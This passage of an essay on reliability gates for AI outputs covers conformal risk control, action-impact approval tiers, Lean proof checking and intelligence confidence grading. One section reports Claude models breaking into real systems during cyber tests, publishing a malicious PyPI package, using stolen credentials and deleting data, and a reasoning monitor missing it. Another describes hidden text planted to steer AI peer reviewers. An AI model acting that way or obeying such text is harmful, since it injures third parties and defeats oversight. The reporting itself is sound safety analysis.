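Both methods control an average over similar cases, so neither gives the probability that one particular payment is correct. Suppose 300 of the 400 outputs accepted at 0.90 are typed invoices with no errors, and the other 100 are handwritten and contain all 11 errors. The overall error rate of 2.75% is accurate, but the company is paying handwritten invoices with an 11% error rate. Separate thresholds for the two kinds would fix this, but each would need its own labelled sample.

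Conformal risk control also averages over the samples a company might have drawn. In one experiment, a system outlined growths in images of the gut, with a target of missing no more than 10% of the growths' pixels. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits came out above 10%. A company draws only one sample, so it might prefer the stronger guarantee of *Learn then Test*. Neither guarantee holds if the system starts to receive different kinds of cases.

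An acceptable average error rate can hide a group of outputs that are not worth accepting. In the table, lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 admits another 200 outputs, of which 13 are wrong. If a review costs $5 and a mistake $100, reviewing these 200 would cost $1,000 and accepting them $1,300. The company should review them, even though the 4% error rate among all 600 accepted outputs is below its break-even rate of 5%. Where costs are known, applying the cost rule to each band of scores is better than applying it to the total.

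### The price of a strict target

Strict limits on the error rate need large samples, even when the sample contains no errors. By the calculation that set the invoice agent's grades, 299 accepted test cases without an error are enough to be 95% sure that the error rate is below 1%. If one of them is wrong, the requirement rises to 473. For a limit of 0.1%, an error-free sample needs 2,995 cases. The required size of an error-free sample is roughly three divided by the limit.

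A $5 review breaks even against a $500 mistake at an error rate of 1%, and against a $5,000 mistake at 0.1%. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, the company needs 299 outputs with no errors. For 0.1% it needs 2,995, so the sample grows in proportion to the stakes. The sample must contain only outputs that the gate would accept. If the gate accepts 40% of outputs, the company has to check about 750 to get 299 accepted ones, and about 7,500 to get 2,995. At $5 each, that costs roughly $3,700 or $37,000 for a single version of a single model.

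More data cannot rescue a system that is wrong too often to begin with. Kotte calculates the smallest share of outputs that any gate must hold back when the system's overall error rate, μ, is above the target:

share held back ≥ (μ − α) ÷ (1 − α)

A system that is wrong 24% of the time must hold back at least 15.6% of its outputs to reach a 10% error target, even if every output it holds back is wrong. In practice, filtering by score also holds back correct answers, which raises the share. Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, with targets of 20% or lower. In 80 of them, a threshold passed the most powerful of three statistical tests. The models were fairly small ones from 2024 and 2025, and stronger models start with fewer errors. A company can still calculate the minimum share it would have to hold back before it pays for anything more elaborate.

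### From answers to actions

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) uses conformal risk control to decide when a language model should reply "I don't know". The system asks Google's Gemini Pro the same question several times and has the model judge how many of its answers agree. The number of matches is the score, and labelled questions are used to set the threshold for answering. The method kept the error rate within the chosen limit on two question sets. On the one with long answers, it abstained less often than methods based on the probabilities the model assigns to its words. The error rate is measured over all questions, including those the model declined to answer. The method also can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

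Errors are harder to count in free text than in account numbers, because someone must first decide whether "the first of August 1965" and "1965" are the same answer. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues decided this with a similarity score, and calibrated its threshold on a small set of hand-labelled answers. A measured error rate therefore still depends on some judgement about what counts as an error.

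*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to agents that operate a phone. Before each tap or keystroke, a separate model scores the risk. Actions below the threshold go ahead. For the rest, another model decides whether to stop, think again or ask the user. The user sets a harm budget, and Feng and colleagues say that with a budget of 1%, no more than 1% of autonomous actions will be harmful on average. Their formula gives a weaker guarantee, because it divides by all proposed actions, including blocked ones.

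The test used 150 harmful tasks and 150 harmless ones. On the harmful tasks, the system achieved the right result 80% of the time, compared with 44% for the underlying agent alone. The rate of needless interventions was 0.4% on harmless tasks and 19% on harmful ones. The harm rate on the harmful tasks was 4.4%, slightly higher than the 3.6% for the agent alone. A harm budget limits harm to a chosen level, which can be as high as or higher than the level without the budget.

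*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several language models debate a question in rounds. After each round, the system finds the most similar past debates with known outcomes, calculates a cautious lower estimate of the chance that the current answer is right, and acts once that estimate is high enough. The user's budget for wrong actions has to cover the chance that the labelled sample is unrepresentative, the risk that remains in accepted answers, and whatever the system's simplified description of a debate leaves out. The last part depends on assumptions that users can test but cannot prove, and Wang and colleagues describe their guarantee as conditional.

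Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) show in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that accurate confidence at each step of a long task does not give accurate confidence in the whole run. If each of 20 steps has a 99% chance of being correct and errors are independent, the whole run succeeds 82% of the time. If errors tend to fall in the same runs, the success rate is higher, up to 99%. A company that wants to control how often runs fail therefore has to label whole runs, and each may take a person hours to check.

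### Decisions that come up five times a year

The most serious objection is that rare, grave decisions provide too few cases to measure an error rate. A firm that assesses five takeover targets a year would need about 60 years to collect 299 error-free cases, and the model would be obsolete long before that. Agents that learn when to ask for help face a similar shortage. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) gives a formula for how many labelled observations are enough to bound the loss from a bad escalation rule. With a signal divided into five levels, each at least 10% likely, and a 5% chance of failure, the formula requires about 1,200 observations of each of the two conditions the agent must tell apart. If one of those conditions is a rare kind of failure, observations of it will run short first.

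Supporters of measured error rates reply that letter grades do not supply the missing evidence. After a model gives five correct answers in a row, its true error rate could still be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence. An officer who gives the model an A at that point has the same five cases as the statistician. With so few cases, *Learn then Test* would approve no threshold, and conformal risk control needs at least 99 labelled cases before it can let any output through under a 1% limit. A person would then review every output, as they would for a model graded F.

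An officer may know things the count leaves out, such as which documents the model had or why this target's accounts are unusual. Jackisch makes the same point about analysts and base rates. This knowledge could make the officer's grade better than the count, but nobody can show that it does without comparing both to outcomes. Rare decisions provide hardly any outcomes to compare.

Sometimes a company can get more cases to test a model on by dividing the work into smaller tasks. A takeover review includes thousands of these, such as matching ledger entries to bank statements, and one set of accounts might contain 2,995 of them. The company could also run the model on old takeovers, or alongside the people who handle new ones, and compare the results. With enough checked entries, it could let the model do the matching without review. People would still decide whether to buy the firm, because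 the error rate on ledger entries does not measure how often the model misjudges a company.

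## The case for judging the action or checking the output instead

A firm that assesses five takeover targets a year has too few cases to show how often its model misjudges a company, whether it records the answer as a letter grade or a percentage. It can avoid the question in two ways. It could decide in advance which actions the model may take alone, based on the damage each could do, and require a person's approval for the most damaging ones however confident the model is. Or it could check the output so thoroughly that the model's record no longer matters.

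### Sorting actions by the damage they could do

The first approach considers whether anyone can undo an action, how far the harm could spread and who would bear it. The invoice company might sort its agent's actions like this:

| Action | Can the company undo it? | Who bears the harm? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a query to a supplier | Yes | Nobody | Agent acts alone |
| Pay an £840 invoice | Usually, by asking for the money back | The company | Agent acts alone, up to a daily limit |
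| Change a supplier's bank account on file | Only for future payments | The company and the supplier | Clerk approves |
| Delete seven years of payment records | No | The company, its suppliers and its auditors | Director approves |

The daily limit is there because small payments add up. A threshold based on the harm from an error would also require more certainty for the deletion than for the draft, but a high enough score would always allow the deletion, whereas here no score is high enough.

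One argument for being so strict is that nobody can test the scores that would justify skipping review of a high-stakes action. If a review costs £5 and a mistake £5 million, a company would need about three million error-free cases to justify skipping the review, and it won't perform an action like deleting its archives often enough to collect them. The threshold also depends on who estimates the cost of a mistake, and a company may leave out harm to its suppliers.

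The British Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) requires an overall ethical risk rating for each use of AI. The rating combines how bad a harm would be with how likely it is, and determines who has to approve the project.

| Risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Secretary, one of the department's top civil servants, or exceptionally ministers |
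| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The part of the ministry that runs the project, which may delegate the decision |

The use of force and "novel and contentious" applications get special attention. If a system presents unacceptable risks, staff must halt it safely until they can manage those risks. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024) describe a toolkit for working out the rating. It starts with a quick triage, and specialists join for projects that score medium or higher.

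This is looser than the invoice company's table. The ministry's approval covers a use of AI rather than each output. Because likelihood counts towards the rating, a reliable system can need less senior approval than an unreliable one that could do the same damage. The rating is for *residual* risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended, so optimism about the safeguards lowers it too. An organisation that wants some actions to need approval regardless of the model's record would have to sort actions by impact alone.

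An agent that runs commands all day needs a rule for individual actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, has one. In "auto mode" the agent works autonomously, and classifiers, programs that sort actions into categories, block the ones they identify as dangerous. Anthropic has since tested these classifiers against three real incidents.

### When the agent is wrong about where it is

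In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. A partner company had built the tests, in which a model had to retrieve a secret piece of data from a fictional target. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 found a free email provider, registered an account with PyPI (the main public repository of Python software), and published three versions of a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation.

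Any rule based on consequences needs a correct description of the action. The same command to publish a malicious package can be harmless on a simulated network and an attack on strangers on the real one. If the description comes from the agent, an agent that misjudges its surroundings will label a serious action harmless, and the rule will allow it. Human approval might not have helped, because the people running the tests also thought the network was closed. The rule can also miss a harmful sequence of actions. Getting an email address and opening an account are minor, reversible steps, so a gate that checked one action at a time would probably have allowed both.

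Clearer evidence might not have corrected the mistake. Anthropic showed the results of Mythos 5's commands one at a time to separate copies of the model, and the copies were much more likely to take them as signs of a real system. But when researchers edited the record to make it more obvious that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

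Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Its mistake was about what it was allowed to do, so a rule would also need a list of authorised targets.

The problem can also occur without a misconfiguration. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

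A more robust rule would use facts the agent does not supply, such as the network address a command will reach or the owner of the account it will use. If the network had held every upload to an outside address for approval, the package would not have reached PyPI based on the model's output alone. Such a rule would also delay many harmless uploads.

Anthropic found that the auto-mode classifiers would have blocked two of the three incidents it examined in depth. Its classifiers for cyberattacks would have blocked all three, but they were off, as is standard in such tests. A newer monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Three incidents are too few to give a success rate, and Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to attack anything.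 But the monitor's failure shows the risk of checking an agent by reading its own account of what it is doing.

### Checks that make the source irrelevant

Authors can influence a reviewer too. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a preprint with text hidden in a figure, in tiny type that matched the colour of the graph. The text instructed AI reviewers to give the paper a "balanced but ultimately good review". Checking an output can replace trust in its source only if the source cannot influence the result of the check.

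The check must also pass almost no wrong outputs. Suppose a source gets a share *e* of its outputs wrong, and the check passes a share *f* of the wrong outputs and a share *t* of the correct ones. The share of errors among the outputs that pass is then

*e* × *f* ÷ (*e* × *f* + (1 − *e*) × *t*)

If *f* is zero, the result is zero, whether the source is wrong 1% of the time or 99%. But the invoice company's records confirmed 10% of wrong proposals, so among payments with a claim grade of 1, the E agent's error rate was still more than five times the B agent's.

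Mathematics comes closest to a check with an *f* of zero. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, so that a computer can check every step. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 problems. Outsiders had no record on which to grade the model, so it would have started at F in the Admiralty Code. But about 45% of the papers came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, so readers of those papers had something to examine besides the model's reputation.

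OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair proofs. None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code.

That is only weak evidence for checking. All three withdrawals came from one error, and more than half the papers had no Lean code, so the error could easily have fallen among them by chance. The stronger argument is that Lean rejects any proof with a step that does not follow, so a sign error that breaks the proof stops it from compiling. Even so, *f* is not quite zero, because Lean is software and has had a bug in the part that is supposed to reject invalid proofs.

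### A proof covers only its formal statement

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to decide whether that statement matches the claim they care about. Xena gives an example of a Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but it is false because it covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

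Someone would notice this slip as soon as they tried to prove the statement. A true statement that is weaker than the paper's claim is more dangerous, because its proof will compile. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, Xena counts around 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main result. Still, a gate that accepted any paper whose Lean code compiled would have passed about 13% of these theorems without checking the main claim.

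So someone has to read the statement, which may take a minute or several weeks. The AI company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. Its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not yet met anyone who had carefully checked the hardest of them. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-written formalisations, carries a notice that people still need to check whether the formal statements are faithful to the originals.

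Proofs about software have the same limit. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and, in the process, found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Such proofs used to be rare because they took experts so long. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

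The proofs described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) apply only to 239 specified test programs, with inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux. Within those limits, the programs will not crash or misuse memory, but they could still return wrong answers. A company worried only about crashes under these conditions could rely on the proofs without asking who wrote them, while a company that needs correct answers would need a different proof.

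In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is choosing what to prove and which assumptions to make. Their employer sells verification services, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the OpenAI papers support it.

Most practical decisions have no formal statement to prove. Ordinary software can confirm that the lines of an invoice add up to its total and that the account number matches the one on file, but it can't confirm that the plumber fixed the pipe. Nobody can derive "this firm is worth buying" or "the *Marisol* is carrying missile parts" from definitions. Checking claims like these means opening the containers or having a person redo the analysis, which is the expense the gate was supposed to avoid.

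Many outputs can be checked only in part. A program can run an agent's code against a set of tests, or search a proposed timetable for clashes, in far less time than a person would need to redo the work. But tests miss some bugs, and a timetable without clashes may still give a teacher six lessons in a row. Because such checks miss some errors, the source's track record still matters in deciding whether to act on the output.

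### Combining both with a grade

Grading can be used alongside either alternative. A correct output can still lead to a harmful action. For example, a script could be proven to delete every payment record without crashing. Sorting actions by consequence does not identify the wrong payments among the thousands that an agent is allowed to make on its own.

In JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence declines to provide a scale of dependability but requires confidence in a system to be "commensurate with the reliance placed upon it". A company could turn that into a rule by setting a minimum grade for each class of action. The agent might need a B to draft queries and an A to pay invoices, while a change of bank account would go to a clerk even at A1. The grade could then add a review but never remove one that the action itself requires. Without that restriction, a run of good results could gradually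 lead the company to exempt high-consequence actions from approval.

The results of checks count toward the claim grade. If the company had a formal proof of everything it needed to know about an output, it could ignore the source's letter. If the proof covered only part of that, such as the arithmetic, the company would still need the letter for the rest.

The combination saves the most work on frequent actions with moderate consequences, where a company can collect a record and tolerate an occasional mistake. It is little help to the firm with five takeovers a year, because buying a company is hard to undo and no program can check the judgement.

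## The case that reliability labels do not protect decisions

Setting a minimum grade for each class of action helps only if people award the grades carefully and read them as intended. Some of the strongest doubts about both come from inside the American intelligence agencies. In 2019 the National Intelligence University, which teaches the agencies' staff, completed a paper on whether the agencies should keep using confidence levels, and ODNI released it in 2024.

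The university accepted that the levels make sense in theory. But the agencies had generally not used them as intended, and attempts to correct this had largely failed.

### Ratings that came before their definitions

In American intelligence estimates of the 1950s and 1960s, "confidence" often meant the statistical margin of error around a number, such as a figure for Soviet production. Analysts later applied the word to political judgements, for which they had no formula for calculating a margin of error.

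*Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges* (Marchio, 2026) describes an early trial of separate marks. In January 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency began printing in some of its reports a percentage for the chance that a judgement was right and an A, B or C for the analyst's confidence in the source material. It then surveyed 750 readers, of whom 128 replied. Most of those who replied liked the percentages, but few were enthusiastic about the letters, and the agency dropped the letters that July. The survey recorded only what readers liked, and few readers answered it.

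Explicit confidence levels became common in the early 2000s, still without clear definitions. The 2007 version of Directive 203 required analysts to give a level and explain its basis, but did not define the levels. Most agencies settled on high, moderate and low, but disagreed about what each one required. All of them gave most weight to the quality of the sources. Some also considered how many assumptions the analyst had made, how hard the question was, or whether someone might be deceiving the analyst. Two agencies could therefore give the same judgement different ratings without either making a mistake. Agencies often issued new guidance only after a problem had occurred, and were still issuing it in December 2018.

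The National Intelligence University also noticed "what appears to be a default to 'moderate' for most products", though it gave no count. It set out four options:

- **Reinforce.** Keep the levels and write clear criteria for every agency, after a trial that is allowed to fail. This might reduce the default to "moderate", but it assumes that the underlying concept is sound, and the university suspected that it was not.
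- **Refine.** Take the concept apart and rebuild it, for example because the levels cannot show important changes in certainty.
- **Replace.** Find another way to measure and convey uncertainty.
- **Do nothing.**

The university did not choose between them. It asked readers for their views and called for more research on whether confidence levels are useful.

### Why Sylvania cannot "almost certainly" invade with low confidence

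The university illustrated its doubt about the concept with two invented judgements. In one, an analyst judges with moderate confidence that Sylvania will "probably" invade Freedonia tomorrow, which the university called plausible. In the other, the analyst judges with low confidence that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade, which it called nonsensical. In its view, probability and confidence are distinct but not separable.

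Some arithmetic shows why. Suppose low confidence means that the next report could easily change the estimate, as with the new dictator and his army chief. Today's estimate should already allow for the reports that might arrive, so it should equal the average of the estimates that could replace it, weighted by their chances. If today's probability is *p*, the chance *q* that the next report cuts it to a lower figure *x* has a ceiling:

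*q* ≤ (1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *x*)

If *q* were any higher, the average would fall below *p* even if every other possible report raised the estimate to 100%. An analyst who puts the invasion at 97% can therefore allow at most a 7.5% chance that the next report will cut the figure to 60%. An analyst who puts it at 65% can allow up to a 50% chance of a cut to 30%. Analysts can therefore have much lower confidence in an estimate near the middle of the scale than in one near either end.

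This reasoning depends on what "confidence" means. If it means the quality of the sources, an analyst can have low confidence in a judgment and still sensibly call it almost certain. For example, an analyst with no sources in Sylvania could write that it will almost certainly *not* invade anyone tomorrow, because countries rarely do.

The university complained that the same factors affect both a probability and the confidence in it, so readers cannot tell what the second rating adds. A gate that required both "very likely" and "high confidence" would have the same problem. It might catch a weakness that the probability did not reflect, or it might penalise the same thin evidence twice, depending on what the grader meant by confidence.

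### "High confidence" in October 2002

Members of Congress asked for the American intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons in September 2002, during a debate about military action. The agencies had never produced a national estimate devoted to the subject, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of a Senate committee's report. Britain's Iraq Inquiry dates the classified estimate to 1 October and a public version to 4 October.

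The classified version rated some of its main judgements. The Parliament of Australia's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* reproduces the list, which comes to this:

| Confidence | Judgements |
|---|---|
| High | Iraq is continuing, and in some areas expanding, its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes; it has banned chemical and biological weapons and missiles; the agencies are not detecting parts of these programmes; Iraq could make a nuclear weapon within months to a year of getting enough material |
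| Moderate | Iraq does not yet have a nuclear weapon or the material for one, but is likely to have a weapon by 2007 to 2009 |
| Low | When Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, would use such weapons; whether he would mount secret attacks on the United States; whether in desperation he would share chemical or biological weapons with al-Qaida |

The high rating for chemical weapons hid considerable doubt. Elsewhere the estimate reported "little specific information" on Iraq's chemical stockpile, yet put it at 100 to 500 metric tons. Its claim that Iraq had mobile plants for making biological agents came largely from Curveball, a source who fabricated information. The ratings also hid disagreement. The State Department's intelligence bureau saw no compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive nuclear programme, but the list referred to the bureau's view only beside the judgement rated moderate.

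In the moderate judgement, one rating covers both a statement about 2002 and a forecast for at least five years later, and the forecast contains its own likelihood term. The low-rated items don't show which way the agencies leaned, so a reader can't tell whether the agencies thought a secret attack on the United States was improbable or had no idea.

Still, the low ratings contained a real warning, because they covered whether Iraq would attack the United States or arm terrorists, which mattered a great deal to how dangerous Iraq was. The warning did not prevent the invasion in March 2003. The governments involved had other reasons for war, so nobody can tell from the list how much its readers relied on it.

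The public version, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), omitted some of the caution in the classified text. The classified opening, "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes, became "Iraq has continued". The judgement that the agencies were "seeing only a portion" of Iraq's efforts became a flat statement that Baghdad "hides large portions" of them.

### The badge on the British dossier

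Britain published its own dossier on 24 September 2002 under the authority of the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), the senior officials who approve British assessments. Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, later led a review of the intelligence. He said in a statement, reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *'Collective' Misjudgements, the Butler Report finds 'Serious Flaws'* (2004), that successive JIC assessments had warned that the intelligence was limited. The dossier did not include those warnings, and its language may have led readers to think the intelligence was fuller and firmer than it was.

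Butler found no deliberate distortion. Sir John Scarlett, who chaired the committee, told the Iraq Inquiry that nobody had consciously decided to leave out the references to limited intelligence. He thought they might have been left out because the dossier opened with an executive summary, which was explicitly a collection of judgements.

Butler called the committee's name a "badge of objectivity" that gave the government's dossier credibility (Salon, 2004). In hindsight, he thought it was a mistake to make the committee's authorship public, because it led readers to rely on the intelligence more than they should have.

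The assessments also had faults. The UK Government's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2005) quotes Butler on the risk that worst-case estimates, "shorn of their caveats", would become the "prevailing wisdom". According to his findings in the Iraq Inquiry, the assessments did not always say when they were describing a worst case. The officials who wrote them also knew less about the sources than the wording suggested. The Iraq Inquiry found that most members of the committee did not know the details of the chains through which reports had come, or that little of the information from "reliable sources" was first-hand. Butler suspected that some normally reliable agents had been reporting on matters outside their usual areas. If so, an agent's good grade would not have covered the unfamiliar subject or the people further back in the chain.

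The dossier also reused the JIC's judgements, in shortened form, for a different purpose. The JIC wrote its assessment of 9 September 2002 partly for military contingency planning, and the Iraq Inquiry records that Butler considered its precautionary judgements appropriate for that purpose. A modest chance that the enemy has chemical weapons justifies issuing protective suits, but a public case for tougher action against another country needs much stronger evidence. The same problem arises with a reliability gate when an output that passed a low threshold for one action is used to support an action that requires a higher threshold.

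### How a label can make a decision worse

Sceptics can draw three objections to gates from this history. The most serious is that people can come to treat a label as permission to act. The JIC's name was not a grade, but a grade could have the same effect if people who saw "high confidence" stopped asking what it was based on. An automatic gate is designed to treat the label as permission. The invoice company's software pays anything graded B1, even if a clerk has noted that the signature on the delivery slip looks odd, because its matrix has no column for such notes.

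Coarse tiers also hide doubt, as they did with the Iraqi stockpile, but narrower tiers may not fix this. The former analyst in The Cipher Brief recalls debates over whether an event was "likely" or "very likely", and thinks "likely" would have been enough for the customer. That may be true of a customer who, unlike an automatic gate, can ask a follow-up question.

Finally, graders may choose the middle rating to protect themselves. An analyst who writes "moderate" avoids the embarrassment of a "high" rating that turns out to be wrong, and avoids having to explain why a "low" judgement is worth publishing. This motive is a guess, because the university did not investigate why the rating was so common, and much of the evidence that agencies work with may really be middling. Either way, if most outputs are rated "moderate", the ratings give a gate little basis for deciding which to let through,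 as with the customs officers whose forecaster wrote "70%" on every container.

### What better rules have changed

Defenders of grading reply that the failure over Iraq came from undefined labels and careless presentation. In 2005 the National Intelligence Council, which produces the American joint estimates, added a page to them explaining its terms. High confidence generally meant that the information was good or that the question allowed a solid judgement, though the judgement could still be wrong. Moderate confidence meant that the information was plausible and came from credible sources, but was not good enough or sufficiently corroborated for a higher rating. Low confidence meant that the information was doubtful or fragmentary, or that there were serious concerns about the source.

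Senior readers still found the ratings confusing, especially when a likelihood term and a confidence level appeared in the same sentence. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, a deputy director at ODNI, issued guidance that distinguished the chance of an event from the analyst's conviction, which reflects mainly trust in the sources. The guidance required the council's products and material for the President's Daily Brief to put the two in separate statements. The 2015 version of Directive 203 extended this rule to all the agencies. Marchio argues that the council's page and the 2015 directive have served readers well, though he is partly judging his own work, since he led the 2014 rewrite of the directive.

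Britain made changes as well. Scarlett explained in the Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002* that the front page of each JIC assessment now has a box on the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence. The UK Government also standardised how different kinds of report describe their sources, and promised to keep its own case separate from the JIC's assessment in any future publication. The last change addresses what the Iraq Inquiry considered the basic mistake, which was the decision to combine the original assessments with an argument for policy. The Inquiry found the wording of the assessments themselves careful.

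The sceptics also have evidence from after the reforms. Four years after the 2015 directive, the National Intelligence University found that the changes had not ended the confusion. The National Intelligence Council had hired a contractor to help clarify what confidence levels represented. Mark Lowenthal, the official who had asked for the council's explanatory page, considered it an intellectual success but wondered whether policymakers ever read it. According to Marchio, ODNI was considering another revision of the directive in September 2025 and might use colour and shading to show uncertainty.

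But the directive still doesn't define high, moderate or low, and putting the two ratings in separate sentences doesn't fix that. The American record is therefore mainly evidence against undefined grades. It is weak evidence against a source grade that stands for a counted error rate, such as the invoice agent's B, because a grader can't default to a middle grade when the letter comes from a count. Graders can do this more easily with claim grades, since somebody often has to judge whether another record supports the output.

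The record also includes no comparison of decisions made with and without labels. Ministers might have been just as sure about Iraq if they had never seen a confidence level.

Definitions would not have stopped anyone from copying a judgement into the dossier without its warnings, or from using a precaution as an argument. Software can prevent some of this by storing each grade's purpose with the output and blocking the grade's use for any other action, but it can't control how people use a conclusion once someone has copied it into a slide.

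## Whether people assign and read grades consistently

Unless a grade is calculated from a count of errors, a person has to assign it and the reader has to interpret it. People may disagree about which grade a report deserves or what a given grade means. Researchers have tested for both kinds of disagreement since the 1960s, mostly among soldiers and intelligence analysts using the Admiralty Code.

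### Most reports get a B2

The earliest evidence comes from an American army field exercise that Baker, McKendry and Mace described in 1968. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) summarises their results. Officers graded fewer than half of the reports. In 87% of the grades they gave, the letter and the number had the same rank (A1, B2, C3, D4, E5 or F6). B2 alone made up 74%.

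Grades like these would be of little use in a gate, because a threshold of B2 would have let through at least 80% of the graded reports and a threshold of A1 about 6%, with few options in between.

The matching ranks do not prove that the officers were careless. Samet points out that when an officer knows nothing else about a claim, the source's record is the best guide to whether the claim is true. Good sources should therefore tend to have good claim grades. But under the code, a claim on which the agency has no other information should get a 4 or a 6. An officer who gives it a 2 because the source is a B has recorded the source's reliability twice.

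Graders may use the source grade as a cue for the claim grade, but not the reverse. *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments of information* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025) cites *The structure of combat intelligence ratings* (Miron, Patten and Halpin, 1978) for this finding.

This habit would be expensive at the invoice company, where a clerk reviewed 67 of the B agent's 1,000 proposals and caught 18 errors. Suppose the person grading claims knows the agent is good and therefore raises the grades of half of those 67 to 1, whether the proposals are right or wrong. The software would then pay about 966 proposals, including 11 wrong ones instead of two. The total cost would rise from £4,670 to about £22,300, more than twice the £10,000 it would cost to review every proposal.

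Vague wording makes the problem worse. Irwin and Mandel (2019) argue in *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production* that the standard methods hide the grader's subjectivity when they should guide it. "Usually reliable" can mean quite different things to different officers. The scale also does not distinguish a source who saw the event from one who heard about it, or show whether the source was competent to judge what they reported.

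People can interpret "reliability" itself in different ways. *From Unreliable Sources* quotes research suggesting that some analysts might treat it as the probability of the report if the claim is true, and others as the probability that the claim is true given the report. In the earlier invented example of an A5, the first probability was 95% and the second was 28%.

Irwin and Mandel also suggest why B2 is popular. They call it the "accountability sweet spot" because an officer who writes B2 presents the report as valuable without sounding overconfident or uncritical. Like the motive suggested for the American analysts who rated most products "moderate", this one is plausible but wasn't measured. Some of those B2 reports must also have been good reports from good sources.

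More detailed instructions, the obvious remedy for inconsistent grading, did not help in the one early trial. Baker and Mace had officers on an intelligence course grade reports, and compared their grades with the school's answers. The officers' source grades differed from the school's about one time in seven, and their claim grades differed about half the time. A flow diagram that led the officers through a series of simple questions did not improve the results.

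Irwin and Mandel would replace the all-purpose scale with flexible guidelines suited to the context, including questions an analyst should ask about a source. These might produce better judgements, but they would make it harder to get an answer that software can compare with a threshold, which a gate requires.

### What 37 captains thought the codes meant

Samet studied how officers read grades assigned by someone else. The subjects were 37 US Army captains near the end of a course for intelligence officers, and 21 of them had used the code before. The captains completed a set of written tasks and repeated most of them two weeks later.

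In one task, each captain imagined a report that the enemy would attack their camp tomorrow, and estimated the probability of an attack for each of 25 codes, from A1 to E5. These are some of the averages:

| Source grade | Claim grade 1 | Claim grade 3 | Claim grade 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 74% | 38% |
| C | 87% | 60% | 25% |
| E | 75% | 40% | 14% |

The claim grade mattered much more than the source grade. A confirmed report from an unreliable source (E1) seemed twice as likely to be true as an improbable one from a completely reliable source (A5). On average, lowering the source by two grades had about the same effect as lowering the claim by one. This seems sensible, because if independent sources have confirmed that an attack is coming, it hardly matters that the first person to report it often lies.

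The captains' estimates varied widely around these averages. The highest and lowest estimates for each code were on average more than 40 percentage points apart. When the captains saw only one of the two grades, their estimates for both "fairly reliable" and "possibly true" ranged from 40% to 80%. If an action were worth taking only above 60%, either grade would have led some captains to act and others not to.

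The captains agreed much better on how the codes ranked. Samet found an average correlation of 0.89 between pairs of captains' rankings of the 25 codes, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This doesn't show that a gate that needs only an order is safe, because in 200 of the 300 pairs of codes, one code is at least as good on both grades, so nearly anyone would rank them the same way. The other 100 pairs are trade-offs, such as A3 against C1.

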